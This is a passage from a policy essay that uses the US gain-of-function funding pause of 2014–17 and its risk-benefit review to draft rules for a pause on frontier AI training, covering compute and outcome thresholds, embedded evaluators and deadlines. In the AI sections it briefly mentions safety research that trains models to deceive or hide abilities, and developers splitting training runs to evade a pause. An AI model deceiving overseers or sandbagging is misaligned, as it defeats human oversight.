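Some of these researchers received what they called "cease-and-desist" letters from NIH, according to KPBS (2014). Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, told the NSABB on 22 October that her laboratory would have to halt its work on a mouse model during an ongoing outbreak. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland asked why the funding pause included SARS and MERS.

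At a National Academies meeting in December, the coronavirus researchers argued that their changes were likely to make the virus worse for mice and not for humans. This persuaded Inglesby, who noted that nobody was trying to make MERS or SARS more contagious in people. He thought it "reasonable and prudent" to end the pause on coronavirus work, according to KRCU Public Radio's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Frieman heard the next day that he could continue. NIH confirmed that it had granted exceptions to all five studies using a mouse model for MERS.

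The wrongful stop thus lasted about two months, or slightly longer for some. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa told BuzzFeed News that his exception came in January 2015 (*The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*). A two-month delay is modest in vaccine research, though it would have mattered more if MERS had begun to spread widely.

NIH released the projects because it considered them urgent for public health, but Inglesby came to support their release because he thought the research did not create the danger that had prompted the funding pause. A definition based on likely effects in humans, with animal results as evidence, might never have covered these projects. Fouchier, whose bird flu work was closer to the centre of the dispute, did not apply for an exception. He asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue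 with the others.

### The bat coronavirus decision

The second case began in May 2016. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases in wildlife, had an NIH grant to investigate the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people, and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The project's yearly report described plans to study new laboratory-made viruses related to SARS and MERS. NIH replied that this could be gain-of-function research subject to the funding pause, and asked for more information.

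EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the MERS-related viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. It argued that the others were only "SARS-like" and were based on a natural virus that had never been shown to infect humans. It also offered to stop and inform NIH if any of the new viruses grew much better than expected. On 7 July NIH decided that the work was not reasonably anticipated to enhance pathogenicity or transmissibility, and that the funding pause did not apply. It made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant. If a new virus grew more than a set amount better than the natural strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it immediately and send NIH the data.

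NIH reached this decision largely by email. The messages appear in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that obtained them through a lawsuit. The officer in charge of the grant asked more than a dozen colleagues for any concerns, and several replied that they had none. One branch chief wrote that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS-related experiments had more potential to be gain-of-function research, but was satisfied with the stopping condition. The group also found that the Wuhan laboratory had already made two of the SARS-like viruses in September 2015, a date EcoHealth gave NIH nine months later.

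In January 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General published *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, an audit of how NIH had supervised the grant. The auditors expressly declined to judge whether NIH had been right about the funding pause, calling this a scientific question beyond their expertise. The audit therefore does not prove that NIH broke the rules of the pause or that it followed them.

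By 2018, the stopping condition had become a duty to notify NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. EcoHealth's report on the year ending in May 2019 was due that September, but NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it the next month. After reading the report, NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

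EcoHealth disputes this, saying that NIH misread the experiment, that its previous report, in 2018, had described the same experiment, and that NIH's online system locked it out when it tried to submit the later report. The auditors found no evidence that EcoHealth had fully uploaded the late report in 2019. They agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly explained what "immediate" meant. NIH could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment, and EcoHealth could not obtain the laboratory's records from Wuhan.

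NIH's defenders can argue that the definition depended on what scientists expected beforehand. Officials had some reason to expect no enhancement, because EcoHealth cited a 2015 study in which a related combination had made SARS less infectious, and a surprising result three years later does not make that expectation unreasonable. Anthony Fauci and Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, both told Congress that the experiments fell outside the definition. U.S. Right to Know also acknowledges that the viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have given rise to it.

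Critics reply that NIH relied on assurances from the organisation it was supposed to be checking. EcoHealth's letter cited a 2016 study without mentioning its conclusion that this group of bat viruses could infect people directly. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist and longtime opponent of such research, calls the decision a clear violation of the funding pause. He says that "SARS viruses" obviously included close relatives of SARS, and that calling them "technically not covered" was a deliberate misrepresentation.

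Much of the disagreement is about what "reasonably anticipated" means. NIH's decision was defensible on the evidence it had if the phrase means "likely", but it is hard to defend if the phrase means "foreseeable", because NIH wrote a stopping condition for the same result it had decided was not reasonably anticipated. Under either meaning, the emails support the criticism that officials checked too little. The audit shows that the stopping condition failed as a safeguard, because NIH learned of a possible breach about two years late.

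The two cases also show why wrongly stopping a project is easier to correct than wrongly letting one proceed. The MERS researchers knew that NIH had stopped them, had good reason to complain, and won over a leading critic in public. When an agency wrongly lets a project proceed, the scientists have no reason to object, and outsiders may not know that anyone made a decision. To catch that error, someone other than the agency and the researchers has to see decisions about scope when officials make them.

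### Drafting the line for AI

A training pause could follow the 2014 wording and define what it covers by expected outcome. It might forbid any training that could be reasonably anticipated to produce a model better at tasks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or AI research than the best model available when the pause began. The 2023 open letter took roughly this approach, using GPT-4 as the baseline, but it gave no way to measure whether another system was "more powerful".

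Alternatively, the definition could rely on a measurable input, forbidding developers to use more than a fixed amount of computation on any one model. Computation is usually counted in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. An auditor can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion. Officials could apply such a limit without a forecast, as they could the list of three viruses in 2014.

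In 2014, the agency that had chosen to fund the work also decided unclear cases. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the company that wants to train the model, which has far more at stake than a funding agency. Ian Lipkin told the NSABB that not all scientists can adequately assess the value of their own work, and that their institutions may have conflicts of interest. He wanted a second review by a government group with expertise in science and ethics. The same reasoning favours an outside decision-maker for AI, with expertise suited to the activity under review.

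A new pretraining run is the easiest activity for a pause to cover. An input line would apply before the run began, and an auditor could settle most doubts from data-centre records. An outcome line would usually cover the run too, but a company could claim that it expected only a cheaper model, no more capable than its last one. Developers can forecast a model's prediction error much better than its specific abilities, so a government agency would struggle to disprove that claim before the run. The input line would become less effective as training methods improved, because a run just under the limit can eventually match one that used to need far more computation. The agency would have to lower the limit during a long pause, preferably on a published schedule.

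A line that covers only pretraining would not cover reinforcement learning on an existing model, and Anthropic's delay has this gap. An outcome line should cover it, but a company could divide the work into many short rounds and truthfully claim that it expected little improvement from each. To prevent this, every round has to be compared with the best model available on the day the pause began. An input line works only if it includes the computation that has gone into the model at every stage. That total is hard to calculate because much of the computation is used to run the model on practice tasks, which can look like serving customers. An auditor inside the company would have to decide which computation to include.

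Fine-tuning an open-weight model raises a problem that hardly existed in 2014. The developer of such a model has published its weights, so anyone can run it or train it further. Fine-tuning is a short additional round of training that adapts a model to a particular use. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes. A threshold on computation that counted only the hospital's own would rightly exclude this work. A threshold that also counted the original developer's computation could cover it, and would repeat the MERS mistake in every hospital, university and small company that adapts a large model.

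A pause defined by outcomes could in principle allow a hospital to fine-tune a model and still forbid someone else to fine-tune the same model for cyberattacks. But that person needs few chips, has no grant officer and doesn't have to tell anyone. No agency could review all such work beforehand. An agency would do better to exempt fine-tuning that uses less than a published fraction of the computation used to train the original model, and to review individually only the projects that exceed it.

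Both definitions would miss most small experimental runs. These use little computation and produce weak models, but developers use them to learn which methods will work at larger scale. They resemble the gene studies and computer models that the 2014 FAQ excluded. A company could spend a training pause testing ideas on small models, as Kawaoka's group worked without live virus, and then use the best ones in its first large run afterwards. Stopping every small run would halt university research and much safety work. A limit on the total computation each large company may use for experiments would be more practical, and it would also stop a company from presenting parts of one big run as separate experiments. The auditor would need to see the whole cluster to decide which runs belong together.

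Training runs for safety research are the closest parallel to the MERS mouse projects. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive people or hide its abilities, to test whether their methods can detect this. An outcome line that covered dangerous tendencies as well as abilities would stop this work even when the model was small, because the experiment is meant to produce the harmful property. An input line would allow small experiments but stop large ones, whatever their purpose.

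Exempting anything labelled safety research would be too broad. Training a more capable model to supervise other models is arguably safety work, but it also produces a more capable model. Copying the national security half of the 2014 exception would also be risky. Governments already regard leading in AI as a matter of national security, so officials could use that exception to exempt almost any frontier training run. A narrower exception would require an agency head to explain in writing why a smaller or existing model could not answer the safety question, and to publish as much of that explanation as security allowed.

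The agency could attach a stopping condition to an exception, but it would need to be more exact than the one NIH gave EcoHealth. It should specify the tests, how often evaluators will run them during training, the result that stops the run, and a deadline, in hours, for reporting that result. Evaluators should receive the results directly rather than wait for the company's next progress report.

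## Running the review and keeping it to time

The funding pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, so its length depended on how quickly officials could review the research and write that policy. They planned to finish in about nine months and took 38. About half of those 38 months passed after the expert advice was ready.

### Who did the work

The plan that the U.S. Government published in October 2014 called for the NSABB to draft recommendations and for the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to hold a conference where scientists could criticise the draft. Officials allowed six months for these two steps, then three more to develop, approve and publish the policy.

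The board divided its two-part charge between two working groups. The first, with 13 voting members, met from December 2014 to April 2015, mostly by telephone, and wrote a framework setting out what the risk-benefit assessment should examine. The second, a group of 18, began work on the recommendations in June 2015. Both also had non-voting members from federal agencies. The full board met in public six times before it finished.

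NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. NIH's Office of Science Policy managed the whole process, and its staff met Gryphon every week, so NIH was running a review of research it paid for. Kenneth Berns, who co-chaired both working groups, acknowledged at the board's January 2016 meeting that NIH had a vested interest in the research continuing, and asked who else should have the final say over it. Alta Charo, a law professor, suggested that the White House science office convene outside advisers before funding decisions, according to NSABB minutes (2016).

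The National Academies held two symposia. At the first, in December 2014, participants discussed how to assess the risks and benefits, which helped the board decide what Gryphon should study. Many also said that the term "gain-of-function" was too broad, and the board later set out to identify the smaller group of experiments that raised real concern. At the second, in March 2016, participants discussed the finished assessment and the board's draft advice. The Academies did not seek consensus there or make recommendations of their own.

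### The ethics paper

A risk estimate cannot determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. NIH therefore commissioned a separate paper from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. It asked him to survey the ethical arguments and propose a way of making decisions, but not to recommend whether any experiment should go ahead. He presented early work to the board in September 2015 and delivered a draft that December.

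Selgelid proposed eight principles, several of which are matters of degree. The riskier an experiment is, the more important its question must be. An experiment also becomes more acceptable as people grow more confident that its benefits will exceed its risks, that no safer method would do as well, and that the remaining risk is manageable. Under his principle of justice, countries that fund the research should share its benefits widely and compensate anyone it harms. Under the remaining principles, policy should reflect the public's values and tolerance for risk, rest on evidence, and involve other countries.

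David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, told the board in January 2016 that both the paper and the board's draft dealt superficially with the global side of the problem. Joseph McDade, a board member, thought the draft had not integrated the ethical principles well. Under a sliding scale, a riskier experiment needs a better reason, but officials also have no cut-off for deciding when the reason is good enough. Selgelid answered that policy need not be all or nothing, because the response can become stricter as the concern grows.

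### Where the time went

| Stage | Plan of October 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice, to 24 May 2016 | Six months | 585 days |
| White House guidance, to 9 January 2017 | Three months for the whole policy | 230 days |
| HHS framework, to 19 December 2017 | No separate stage | 344 days |
| Total | Less than a year | 1,159 days |

The advice took about three times as long as planned, and the policy took about six times as long.

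Getting the assessment started took the first 200 of the 585 days spent on the advice. NIH did not advertise the contract until 24 December 2014, 68 days into the pause. NIH's *Conducting Risk and Benefit Analysis on Gain-of Function Research* (2014) then gave bidders only until 9 January, 16 days that included Christmas and New Year. Gryphon won the contract in March, but the board did not approve the framework for its work until 5 May. By then the six months allotted for all the deliberation had passed.

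The chair, Samuel Stanley, admitted at the May meeting that the one-year timetable was "possibly too ambitious", according to the minutes (NSABB, 2015). The October plan had set aside no separate time for hiring a contractor or producing an assessment. The two officials who had managed the board's work since it began had also both moved to other jobs, which may have made things worse, though the minutes don't record whether this caused any delay.

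Gryphon then took 217 days to produce its draft report, dated 8 December 2015. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the work as an eight-month study. Rocco Casagrande, who led it, briefed the board on his plans in May and reported on progress in September. The working group began receiving results in November. The board had dropped a few items from the framework so that Gryphon could cover the most likely concerns properly with the time and money available.

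Debate and revision took up the last 168 days. The NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015), the first draft of its advice, is dated 23 December, about two weeks before the January meeting. After that meeting, Stanley decided to make no substantive changes until the March symposium had discussed the draft. The wait added about two months, but the advice changed a good deal as a result. The January draft had four recommendations and the May draft had seven. After the symposium, the working group added a recommendation for an advisory body to keep the policy under review. It also refined its description of the experiments that needed extra scrutiny.

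The board approved the advice unanimously on 24 May 2016, close to the revised timetable from the May 2015 meeting. At that meeting, NIH's Carrie Wolinetz expected the government's own policy process to begin by mid-2016. Once the planners had allowed for the assessment, they forecast the rest of the expert stage well. They set no end date for the policy process, though Wolinetz expected it to lead "eventually" to a policy.

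Gerald Epstein of the White House science office coordinated that process and later wrote a history of these policies. According to an NSABB summary (2016), he reminded the board at the May 2016 meeting that its recommendations were only advisory, and said that some would be easy to turn into policy and others would not. His office published its guidance 230 days later, eleven days before President Obama's term ended.

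Under the original plan, the pause would end as soon as the government adopted the new policy. But the January 2017 guidance added a stage by requiring each department to set up its own review process. HHS, which includes NIH, took another 344 days. The new administration's health secretary took office in February and resigned in September, so the final rule came out under an acting secretary. This turnover probably slowed the work, but the causes of the delay are harder to trace than those of the board's public delays because officials did the work inside the government. Writing a rule of this kind does not obviously take eleven months, since HHS had been using one for H5N1 since 2013.

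Officials could also have lifted the pause on some of the research earlier. By January 2016 the board's working group had concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, but the funding pause kept its broad 2014 definition for almost two more years. The government could have narrowed the pause to that subset while it finished the policy.

### Too fast and too slow

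Some critics thought the review was rushed. Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that the public had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages before a "soft" deadline of 31 December. He limited his comments to the chapter on laboratory accidents. He found that it often gave no sources for its data, and suspected that Gryphon "could have used much more time" too.

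His complaint is fair about the January meeting, since few people could have checked the whole report before the board discussed it. But NIH (2016) compiled written comments received between 13 December 2015 and 24 May 2016. The board waited until after the March symposium to make revisions, so comments that arrived in January or February could still affect the advice.

Nicholas Evans, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a different objection in May 2015. He asked how NIH could have chosen Gryphon before the board had finished the framework, and why nobody had explained the choice. NIH could easily have published its reasons, but waiting for the framework before seeking bids would probably have added two or three months, given how long it took to award the contract.

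At the same meeting, Tom Inglesby said that the review had involved very few people from other countries and had not meaningfully engaged doctors and public health workers, although they would be the first to deal with an escaped virus. He also did not think it was reasonable to give members of the public three minutes each at a single meeting. Wolinetz replied that there would be another National Academies forum and people could still take part once the government began writing the policy. Christopher Viggiani, the board's acting director, said that NIH had chosen the board partly because it met in public and took comments.

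Those replies describe ways for people who already follow the subject to comment. Marcelle Layton, a board member, recalled that in the early 2000s officials had held well-attended forums on smallpox vaccination in several cities. She acknowledged that it might be hard to consult the public so thoroughly within the review's timetable. In January 2016 Inglesby asked for the risks and benefits to be assessed "without time constraints".

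The review was too slow for researchers whose work had stopped. Stanley worried in May 2016 that the pause had discouraged young scientists from entering the field. Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the assessment at Gryphon, told the board that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might cover it. Extra months of consultation prolong that uncertainty, so they are easier to justify when the definition is narrow and scientists can quickly find out whether it applies to them.

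### How long AI developers could wait

AI companies replace their best models every few months. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Google released Gemini 3 Pro about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pace was similar in late 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it replaced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of a combined index of benchmarks. Eight days later, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model roughly matched it.

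If a company releases a new model about every three months, the nine months planned in 2014 would span three releases, and the 1,159 days the pause lasted would span about a dozen. This somewhat overstates the number of frontier training runs a pause would stop, because companies can make some new versions by training an existing model further. But it gives an idea of the commercial pressure a slow review would face.

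A review could withstand more of that pressure if every leading developer paused, because no better model would appear and the evidence would stay current. A review of nine months or a year might then be bearable, though the public would wait longer for what the next models could do. If one company paused alone, its rivals could release two or three new models before such a review finished. The reviewers would be studying a model that was no longer at the frontier, and the company would have strong reasons to resume before the review was done.

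A company acting alone can therefore probably pause for weeks or a few months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is in that range, as is the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like the law to require. Six weeks into the 2014 pause, NIH had not yet advertised for a contractor. After 90 days it had received bids but had not chosen one. A pause that short could produce a useful outside review only if the reviewers were ready to start on the first day.

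### Evaluators already inside the companies

Some reviewers are already in place. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to what its employees have. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

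In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

At these two companies, embedded evaluators could save most of the five months that NIH took to get a contractor in place, because they already have agreements and access and are learning how the companies work. An agency that ordered a pause could ask them for evidence the same day, if their agreements or the law allowed it.

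Even with evaluators ready to start, deciding what the review should ask would take time. The NSABB's working group spent from December to April on that question, and Gryphon was still waiting for the answer after it had won the contract. For AI, somebody would have to decide beforehand which abilities and failures to test for, which existing model to compare against, and what evidence would justify resuming training. An agency could publish such a framework now and revise it as models change. If it waited until a pause began, the evaluators could start testing immediately but might test for the wrong things.

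The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. A company that wanted to resume training could object to widening the scope or redact a finding that counted against it. The agency would need the unredacted report, even if the public could not see all of it. The law would have to guarantee access for as long as the pause lasted. Six people may be too few to examine a large developer quickly, and an industry-wide pause would need evaluators at every company it covered.

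Evaluators can report what a model does, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. In 2014–17, that question went to an advisory board that met in public, and critics of the review still thought too few people had a say. A 90-day training pause would leave even less time for public consultation, so most of it would have to happen beforehand, while officials were writing the framework.

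### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

Under the 2014 announcement, the pause would end once the government adopted a policy, but there was no deadline for adopting one. This kept the research stopped until the review was complete, as Inglesby and other critics of the research wanted. It also meant officials faced no fixed consequence for spending 574 days on the policy after the advice was ready, while the delay hurt the scientists whose projects remained blocked.

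Officials may miss even a firm deadline. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research gave the White House science office a deadline for a new policy, and the office missed it (Reason, 2025). Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, said there was no practical reason for the delay.

A deadline is more effective if the law specifies what happens when it passes. If a training pause lapses automatically, a company can gain by handing over its evidence slowly. If the pause continues automatically, the agency can put off a difficult decision while the company waits, as the government did with virologists after May 2016. Neither default suits the whole review, which needs both evidence from the company and a rule from the agency.

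The law could set separate deadlines for gathering evidence and issuing a rule. While evaluators gathered evidence, the clock would stop whenever a company withheld something they had requested. Once they had reported, the agency would have a fixed period to issue its rule. If it missed that deadline, a provisional rule published before the pause would take effect. In 2014 the government could have adapted the existing H5N1 framework as its provisional rule. A provisional rule might be too lenient because it would be written before the review's findings were available, so the agency should be able to extend the pause once, for a fixed time, if it publishes the unanswered question and explains how it would use the extra weeks to answer it.

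## Commissioning a risk-benefit assessment

During the funding pause, the NSABB relied on the contractor Gryphon Scientific to quantify the risks and benefits of the paused research. Gryphon identified which experiments would most increase the risk of a pandemic, but it could not estimate with any confidence how large that risk was.

### How Gryphon estimated the risk

The assessment had four parts, which Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists as laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits. Gryphon did the most mathematical work on accidents, for which it multiplied three quantities:

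Risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak

Gryphon estimated the chance of infection with fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as an infected laboratory worker, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both are needed, and adds them if either is enough, at least when both are rare. For example, if a spill happens once in 1,000 experiments and a respirator independently fails once in 100, both will happen together about once in 100,000 experiments.

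The next step was a branching-process model, which follows an outbreak from person to person. Each infected person passes the virus to a random number of others, who do the same, until the chain dies out or grows too large to control. The outcome depends on both the average number of people each case infects and the variation around that average. If the average is two, but nine cases in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects twenty, a single infected worker will usually start no outbreak. SARS and MERS spread unevenly in this way, as Casagrande told the NSABB in January 2016, so most infections in the community would not lead to a second case.

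To estimate the consequences, Gryphon used epidemic models that move a simulated population through four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. It nested these models so that a local outbreak could start others abroad, and varied how well people kept apart.

Many of the inputs were uncertain. For instance, the published literature did not record how often laboratories ran ferret experiments, so Gryphon interviewed people who did the work. It then entered the uncertain inputs as ranges and used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how much the uncertain inputs could change the answer, but not whether an analyst chose the wrong range or left out a way for a virus to escape.

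None of these methods could translate animal results into human ones. Casagrande warned that if a virus spread better between ferrets, nobody could calculate how much more it would spread through a city. Gryphon therefore calculated what would happen if a virus had a given property, without predicting how likely an experiment was to produce that property.

### What Gryphon found

Gryphon expressed the chance of a laboratory infection relative to the chance in work with seasonal flu. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the Monte Carlo results. A higher biosafety level means stricter containment.

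| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 (by definition) |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 (0.07–0.15) |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 (0.21–0.90), mostly of wild birds |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 (0.006–0.02) |

Containment made a large difference to the risk. Gryphon thought moving enhanced seasonal flu strains to biosafety level 3 might offset their added risk, mainly because workers there have extra respiratory protection.

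Gryphon estimated that about 2% of laboratory infections with seasonal flu would cause a local outbreak, and that about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. By these estimates, about one laboratory infection in 250 (0.4%) would lead to a pandemic.

The most important result was that a modified flu virus would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any known wild strain if it both spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people who caught it. Every other combination of these two traits carried less total risk than the 1918 flu, whose fatality rate is usually estimated at about 2.5%. The NSABB later based its definition of gain-of-function research of concern on the same two traits.

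How much a single change would raise a virus's risk depended on the traits the virus already had. Wild bird flu spreads too poorly between people to cause a pandemic, so only greater transmissibility would raise its risk significantly. The same was true of coronaviruses, though a modest increase would make SARS much more dangerous, while MERS would require a large one. COVID-19 later showed how much harm a coronavirus that spreads more easily than SARS can do. In flu strains that had already caused pandemics, only drug resistance significantly increased the risk, and only in rich countries with large stocks of antiviral drugs.

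Gryphon had no way to predict how often someone would deliberately release a virus, so it calculated how often this would have to happen to match the risk from accidents. Secretly infecting one member of the public every 50 to 200 years would be enough, because nobody would monitor that person the way a laboratory monitors its staff. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

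When assessing the risk that information would be misused, Gryphon counted only the danger that new publications would add, so each publication lowers the measured risk of the next one. It found little remaining risk for flu because scientists had already published the relevant methods.

To assess benefits, Gryphon collected the arguments made for and against the research and asked whether safer methods could do the same job. Three kinds of work had no good substitute:

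- Flu strains that grow better are the only near-term way to improve vaccine production.
- Developers and regulators of a new drug need to know whether viruses can evade it.
- Scientists need coronaviruses that sicken laboratory animals in order to study the disease and test treatments.

Other methods could also help scientists choose treatments for seasonal flu, design coronavirus vaccines, or study how coronaviruses adapt to new species.

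The bird flu experiments that had started the controversy contributed less. Gryphon found that they help officials prepare for pandemics, but that other data helps more. The NSABB classed the coronavirus animal models and the vaccine strains as work that did not carry significant risk. Much of the research with the clearest benefits was therefore not what had alarmed people, and this supported a narrower rule than the 2014 definition.

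### Relative risk and the comparator

Gryphon compared an accident involving an enhanced virus with the same accident involving a wild one. This method cancels out some errors. If an analyst overestimates how often gloves tear, both risk estimates rise by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Gryphon also had little choice, because nobody could estimate with any certainty how risky it was to work with the wild viruses.

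But a ratio depends on what is being compared against. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory makes a bird flu virus more transmissible and works with it for a year.

| Virus | Chance of infection | Chance of escaping control | Deaths if it escapes | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild bird flu | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Enhanced bird flu | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100 |
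| Old pandemic strain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 10 million | 200 |

Expected deaths are an average over many hypothetical years, nearly all of which have no deaths. The enhanced virus is 1,000 times as dangerous as wild bird flu but half as dangerous as the old pandemic strain, so a critic and a supporter of the research could each accurately quote one of these ratios.

Now suppose that infections happen once in a million years of work instead of once in 1,000. The enhanced virus's expected deaths fall from 100 a year to 0.1, but both ratios stay the same. An official who sees only the ratios cannot tell which of the two death tolls to expect.

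For pandemic flu, Gryphon initially used the 1918 strain as the comparator. It considered that strain the most dangerous flu virus, but also an acceptable risk, since the government allowed research on it. The NSABB objected that such a dangerous comparator makes any added risk look small, while a mild one can exaggerate it. The government's permission is also weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. If nobody could estimate the baseline risk of working with the 1918 virus, officials could not have based their permission on such an estimate.

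To decide whether an experiment's benefits justify its risks, officials need to know how much more dangerous the resulting strain is than the starting strain, whether it is more dangerous than the worst strain they already permit, and roughly how large the absolute risk is.

### Criticisms of the assessment

The NSABB thought the assessment was comprehensive, objective and generally well done. It treated increases of at least five to ten times as substantial, but said that twofold differences probably fell within the uncertainty of the data. It also noted that Gryphon had studied only the kinds of laboratory that the government usually funds, had not always made clear how reliable its interview evidence was, and had examined the benefits of alternative methods more thoroughly than their risks.

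A more basic problem was that Gryphon described benefits in words, without estimating how likely each was or how much good it would do. Officials could not compare the benefits with the risks on one scale, so they had to weigh the two themselves. The board conceded that Gryphon's approach might be the best anyone could do with the available information.

Klotz tried to supply the missing absolute figure. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal flu, over 20 years. Klotz found this hard to believe, since a worker with flu would probably blame family or friends, and might not notice a mild case. For its own rough estimate of absolute risk, Gryphon had supposed that three infections had gone unreported. Klotz used that guess to calculate the risk from a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between mammals:

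1. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory per year.
2. Gryphon's relative figure for a SARS laboratory, 0.03, reduces this to 0.0045%.
3. Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic reduces it to 0.000018%, or about one pandemic in 5.6 million years of work by one laboratory.
4. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world's 7.3 billion people and killed 5% of them would cause about 91 million deaths.
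5. Multiplying the last two figures gives 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

Klotz argued that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with that expected toll. He also objected to Gryphon expressing risk as the number of years between pandemics. An interval of millions of years sounds safe, but it leaves out how many people a pandemic would kill.

Klotz thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without first causing what Gryphon counted as a local outbreak. This objection is less convincing. Gryphon treated the first step separately partly because laboratories monitor and isolate their workers, which should stop some chains of infection early. Klotz also applied a figure for seasonal flu to a virus to which people would have little immunity, which may have made his estimate too low. His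 calculation is most useful for showing how much depends on Gryphon's guess of three infections, since the answer would change in proportion if the true number were zero or ten.

Gryphon's own estimates of absolute risk were correspondingly wide, spanning a factor of 50. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's report suggested a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic.

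### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

Critics and supporters disputed the absolute risk of gain-of-function experiments before Gryphon began its assessment. In May 2014 Lipsitch and Galvani argued that even a moderate programme of such experiments would endanger many lives. Later that year Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of laboratory accidents to estimate the danger.

American laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous pathogens or toxins from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven reports involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. For laboratories at biosafety level 3, Lipsitch and Inglesby counted four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Outbreak models suggested that between 5% and 60% of infections with a transmissible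 flu virus would spread widely. Multiplying the infection rate by that range gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

Selgelid's ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes a summary of the results by the researcher Daniel Rozell. According to the summary, a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, giving 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. The lower figures are inconsistent, since a 0.01% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 2 million gives 200 expected deaths. At that probability, 2,000 expected deaths would require a pandemic that kills 20 million. The upper figure corresponds to a virus that infects about a third of humanity and kills 60% of those infected, which would require H5N1 to remain as deadly as its known cases suggested after it gained the ability to spread between people.

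In 2015 Fouchier replied with a calculation that started from the same accident data. He argued that his laboratory was safer than ordinary ones because it took special precautions with H5N1, such as vaccinating staff against the virus and keeping antiviral drugs ready, and he lowered the probabilities accordingly. He concluded that his research would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year | One pandemic in |
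|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.000018% | 5.6 million years |
| Fouchier, for his own work | 0.000000003% | 33 billion years |

Fouchier's estimate is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. A gap that large can come from a few modest assumptions, because the calculation multiplies them. Five additional safeguards that each fail one time in 30 would divide a risk by about 24 million if they failed independently. But safeguards often fail together. For example, a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, take the drug or stay at home.

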